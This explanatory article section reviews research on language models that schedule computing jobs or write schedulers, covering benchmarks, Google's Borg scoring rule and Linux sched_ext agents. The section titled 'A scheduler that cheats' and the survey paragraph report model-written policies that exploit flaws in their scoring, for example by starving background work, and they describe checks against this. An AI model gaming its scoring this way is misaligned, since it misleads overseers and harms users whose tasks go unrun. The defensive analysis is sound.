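- **Use of the machines.** On a varied queue of 80 to 100 jobs, the models used the nodes and memory more than 1.4 times as fully as first-come-first-served did. OR-Tools reached about 1.8 times.
- **Waiting time.** On the same queue, jobs waited longer under OR-Tools than under the models. When a fifth of the jobs were extremely long, both models cut the average wait sharply compared with the simple rules.
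- **Fairness.** The models were usually fairer than OR-Tools. But on a queue of small, undemanding jobs, o4-mini was notably unfair. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that it favored easy jobs and left others waiting.

The comparison with OR-Tools is less favorable to the models than it seems. A solver that finishes can't do worse than another method on the objective it was given, and Jadhav and colleagues attribute the long waits to OR-Tools' focus on machine use. An engineer could add waiting time to the objective or set a maximum wait. The experiment does show that a model can balance several aims described in a paragraph without anyone choosing numerical weights for them.

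The fairness result matters more for deployment because nothing enforced the prompt's instruction to avoid starving any user, whereas the simulator enforced the limits on nodes and memory.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 100 real jobs from Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Average waits under the models were close to those under shortest-first, and the machines were as busy as under the other methods. The replay started with Polaris empty, so it can't show whether a model would improve on the laboratory's own scheduler.

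Five runs on a varied queue of 100 jobs gave similar totals. Variation between runs is less of a problem in scheduling than in authorization, since two different schedules can be equally good.

Decision time is the larger obstacle. For 100 jobs, the calls that placed a job took about 700 seconds in total with Claude 3.7 (about 7 seconds per job) and 4,000 with o4-mini (about 40 per job). The paper's conclusion gives one to two hours for the whole process. A 40-second delay hardly matters before an 8-hour job, but one of the test queues consisted of jobs lasting 30 to 120 seconds. The simulated clock advances only when a job arrives or finishes, so the reported waits leave out the time the model took to decide. On a real machine, nodes could have stood idle during those calls.

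### Ten models against 24 rules

*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tests models on a harder problem based on a factory. Each job consists of several operations in a fixed order, and more than one machine may be able to perform an operation. New jobs arrive, machines break down and due dates change during the work. At each step, the model chooses which operation to run next and on which machine.

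The metric is the percentage by which a schedule's makespan, the time until the last job finishes, exceeds the shortest makespan that any method achieved on the same test case. If the shortest is 1,000 minutes, a schedule that takes 1,015 minutes scores 1.5 percent.

The competing fixed rules combine eight ways of choosing an operation with three ways of choosing a machine.

| Scheduler | Mean excess over the best known schedule |
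|---|---|
| Ten language models | 1.01–1.93% |
| Best of 24 fixed rules | 1.11% |
| Median fixed rule | 1.94% |
| Worst fixed rule | 51.52% |

The best-performing model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, was statistically indistinguishable from the best rule. The larger Qwen3-32B did worse, with 1.65 percent. Most of the ten models were small or low-cost models from 2025, so a current frontier model might do better.

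All ten models beat the median rule, some only barely, and none did nearly as badly as the worst rule. A team that had to pick a rule without testing any might therefore prefer a model. But a team with a simulator could try all 24 rules on its own past workload in minutes and then use the best one, which would take almost no compute per decision.

The worst rule was a version of shortest-first that sent the shortest operation to the machine that would process it fastest, which probably overloaded the fast machines while others stood idle. The best rule gave priority to the newest arrival. This works well for finishing a fixed set of jobs early, but if jobs never stop arriving, the oldest could wait indefinitely. Makespan doesn't measure individual waits, so it is a poor basis for choosing a scheduler when those waits matter.

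Cao and colleagues also varied how much information a model received. The first level described the immediate choice, the second added summary statistics about the shop, and the third added details of its structure. Asked to reason step by step, the model scored 1.9 percent at the first level, 0.65 at the second and 1.66 at the third, where lower is better. Cao and colleagues call it an "observability paradox" that the model did worse with the fullest information than with the summary. Letting the model use tools to simulate its options roughly tripled the tokens it used, compared with reasoning alone, and didn't improve the score.

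The drop between the second and third levels is weak evidence that additional detail does harm, because the standard error at the third level is about one percentage point, as large as the difference. With 70 test cases, a single schedule about 70 percent longer than the best would be enough to produce both the difference and the standard error. The medians are much closer, at 0.25 and 0.35 percent. A concise summary does seem to help, but one or two very bad schedules may account for the apparent harm from additional detail.

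The 0.65 percent is also lower than the best fixed rule's 1.11 percent. But the prompts differed between the two experiments, and the reference schedules may have too, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that the model is better. The result does suggest that the choice of summary matters at least as much as the choice of model.

### The scoring rule in Google's data centers

A model can also write the scheduling rule, as it can write authorization rules, and ordinary code then makes every decision. A well-known example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify a program. Another program scores each version, and the models then modify the better ones further.

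Google's data centers run on Borg, a cluster manager that assigns jobs to machines. A machine may run out of memory while it still has idle processors, which nobody can then use. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule for ranking machines and found a replacement that reduces this waste. It fits in a few lines:

```
c = processors the job needs / processors free
m = memory the job needs / memory free

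score = -(c + m + c/m + m/c)
```

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalize lopsided placements, because their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB:

| Machine | Free before placement | c | m | Score | Free afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 8 processors, 160 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 | 4 processors, 144 GB |

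The rule chooses machine A, which still has processors and memory in the same proportion afterward. Machine B would have had a lot of memory left but few processors to use it with.

Google's engineers developed the rule with a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent ones before using it everywhere. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

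Google's engineers preferred code to a neural network for scoring the machines because they could read it, debug it and predict its behavior, and because it was easier to deploy. If a placement looks odd, an engineer can recompute the four terms by hand.

The new rule also can't place a job on a machine that lacks room for it, because Borg first finds the machines that can run the job and the rule only ranks those. Kubernetes similarly filters machines before scoring them. A bad formula would have wasted capacity without breaking any of these limits.

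### Language models and the Linux scheduler

The scheduler in the Linux operating system decides which program runs next on each processor, often thousands of times a second. A language model is far too slow to make those decisions, but it can write the code that makes them. Since 2024, a Linux feature called sched_ext has let administrators replace the scheduler with their own program while the computer is running.

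In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked Claude Code to write a simple first-come-first-served scheduler from scratch, with full access to the computer. Only one of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes, 221 model calls and about $6, while an expert typically needs five minutes. For some workloads, the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's existing one. The agent could also have crashed the computer during testing.

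The SchedCP system gives an agent measurements of the workload and a library of existing schedulers, but no administrator privileges. The agent can adjust a scheduler from the library, modify one or write a new one. An agent using Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as it did under the default scheduler. On a benchmark of how quickly programs get a processor, the agent's first choice did worse than the default, but after three rounds of feedback it found a scheduler that cut the longest delays by more than half.

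Those two gains came from selecting and configuring schedulers that people had written. In a separate test, the agent wrote its own schedulers, each of which took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45 to write. Each workload had 39 short tasks and one long one, and the agent chose to start the long task first, which reduced the average completion time by 20 percent. Shortest-first was better in the three-job example because the goal there was a short mean wait on one machine. If the same three jobs run on two machines, starting the 8-hour job first finishes everything by hour 8, while shortest-first takes until hour 9.

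SchedCP checks new code in three stages before using it:

1. Linux's own verifier confirms that the code uses memory safely and always finishes.
2. A second program looks for scheduling faults, such as starvation, that the verifier doesn't cover.
3. The scheduler runs in an isolated virtual machine, which tests whether it works and how fast it is.

Code that passes goes into use gradually, and the software switches back if performance falls.

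### A scheduler that cheats

A successor, *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-5.5 to write complete schedulers and tests them more broadly. The model generated one for each of 120 combinations of computer, main program and competing background work. For three of the four main programs, the goal was to shorten the delay that only the slowest 1 percent of requests exceed; for the fourth, it was to get more work done. Every generated scheduler beat the Linux default on its goal, by 26.5 percent on average and 87.3 percent at best.

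Speeding up the slowest requests sometimes made the average request slower. In a smaller comparison with schedulers written by experts, MorphSched's schedulers were competitive for the database Redis and clearly better for a heavy calculation. These results are good evidence for writing a scheduler for a particular workload, but each test ran one main program with at most one kind of background work, while a busy server may run dozens of programs.

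The main program will nearly always run faster if the scheduler starves everything else, so a model that receives only the main program's speed as feedback may produce exactly that. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the background work and count any shortfall:

```
shortfall = max(0, r × normal output - new output)
            / normal output
```

Here *r* is the share of normal output that the background work must keep, for example 0.85. With *r* at 0.85, if the background work normally completes 1,000 units but now completes 800, the shortfall is 0.05. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if the shortfall is zero and the main program meets its own target. In one case with Redis, the slowest requests became 22.8 percent faster while the background work kept 89.2 percent of its output.

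This check protects total output but not each individual task. If twenty equal background tasks share a computer, a scheduler could give three of them no time and still keep 85 percent of the output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are "not a formal correctness proof" and recommend stronger analysis and longer tests before production use.

Linux provides a separate safeguard for individual tasks. According to the kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the system restores its default scheduler whenever it detects an error or a stalled task that is ready to run. The replacement scheduler can't prevent this, because the code that checks for stalls is outside it.

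### How far the gains extend

Few of these results come from systems in regular use. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that AlphaEvolve was the only one of a group of comparable systems with a reported production deployment. The others scored their candidates in simulators or test programs, and several produced policies that exploited a flaw in the scoring.

The gain also depends on the rule the model starts from. *AgentServeSim* (2026) describes a simulator for servers that run AI agents. A language model revised a good hand-written rule over 50 rounds, which cut the mean completion time by 2.8 percent, from 2,619 to 2,546 seconds. Even a gain this small may be worthwhile on a large fleet, since the improved rule costs nothing extra to run.

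Models have also written strong solvers. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) compares programs written by a coding agent with commercial optimization software. On one family of factory problems, an agent-written solver improved the best known results for all ten cases and solved two open cases to optimality. On another family, in which vehicles carry parts between machines, the commercial CP Optimizer did better. A separate program checked every schedule, so readers can trust the results without relying on the agent's code.

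Checking a schedule is much easier than finding a good one. A short program can confirm that no two jobs overlap on a machine and that every operation comes after those it depends on, then calculate the makespan. An authorization rule is harder to check, because somebody must already know which requests it should allow. Automatic rule-writing therefore suits scheduling better than authorization, at least when the objective covers everything that matters.

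Other designs use a model during operation but call it rarely. In the scheduler for self-driving vehicles described in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), models set the parameters for each time window, and a fixed auction assigns every task. The software therefore calls the models once per window rather than once per task, and the auction can continue if a model fails to return a result. *DSevolve* (2026) instead keeps a library of model-written rules and uses a trained selector to match one to the current state of the factory.

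A model can also predict which jobs will arrive while a separate planner decides what to run, as in *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026). Suppose a machine starts an 8-hour job at noon, and at one o'clock somebody submits a 1-hour job due at three. A rule based only on the current queue can't take the second job into account at noon. A planner with a good forecast might delay the long job, but if the predicted job never arrives, the machine will have sat idle unnecessarily.

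### Slow schedules and harmful ones

Most bad scheduling decisions only waste time. If Mara's overnight experiments finish at 5 a.m. instead of 4 a.m., she probably won't notice. A model can reasonably make choices like this even if it is no better than a good rule, as long as it answers quickly and costs little.

The harm from delay can jump when a job misses its deadline. If a payroll run finishes an hour late, people may not get paid on time, whereas finishing an hour early gains little. Average wait times also don't show starvation, where a job never runs. If 99 jobs wait one minute each and one job never runs, the mean wait of the completed jobs is still one minute.

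The most serious case is a delayed safety task. On Mara's cluster, this could be a job that clears a nearly full disk, copies data before a machine shuts down, or stops an agent that has gone wrong. Such jobs are often short and don't increase throughput, so a model instructed to keep the machines busy may not run them first. A prompt can instruct the model to prioritize them, but o4-mini's unfair schedules show that an instruction may not be enough.

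Fixed code can enforce these requirements and leave the remaining choices to a model:

```
if a safety job is waiting:
    start it on capacity reserved for such jobs

if a job has reached its maximum wait:
    hold the next free resources for it

options = jobs that fit the remaining resources and
          would not make another job miss its deadline

choice = the model's pick from options, within 2 seconds
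if there is no valid choice:
    start the shortest job in options
```

Without reserved capacity, a safety job at the front of the queue still has to wait if every machine has just started an 8-hour job, unless the scheduler interrupts a running job, which may lose its work. Large jobs may also need the scheduler to hold nodes for them as they become free. If small jobs take each free node, a job that needs 128 nodes may never start, because that many may never be free at the same time.

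In the three-job example, with the deadline recorded, this code would offer the model only the 8-hour and 1-hour jobs at hour 0, because starting the 2-hour job would make the 8-hour job late. The best remaining schedule has a mean wait of 3.3 hours, and the worst has a mean wait of 6.0 hours. A poor choice by the model could therefore nearly double the mean wait, but it could not make the 8-hour job late.

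No scheduler can meet every deadline when urgent work exceeds capacity, and the deadline check is only as accurate as the estimated running times. If an agent's job can take either 10 seconds or 300, the operator should plan for the longer time or stop the job at a set time limit. The code should also report when a deadline becomes impossible to meet, so that somebody can add a machine or warn the people waiting for the result.

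The deadline still has to be entered in the field that the code reads. A model could extract "due in nine hours" from the job's description and ask the owner to confirm it. But people and agents who learn that urgent jobs run sooner will be tempted to describe their own jobs as urgent. The cluster therefore needs an authorization rule for who may set a deadline or label a job as a safety task.
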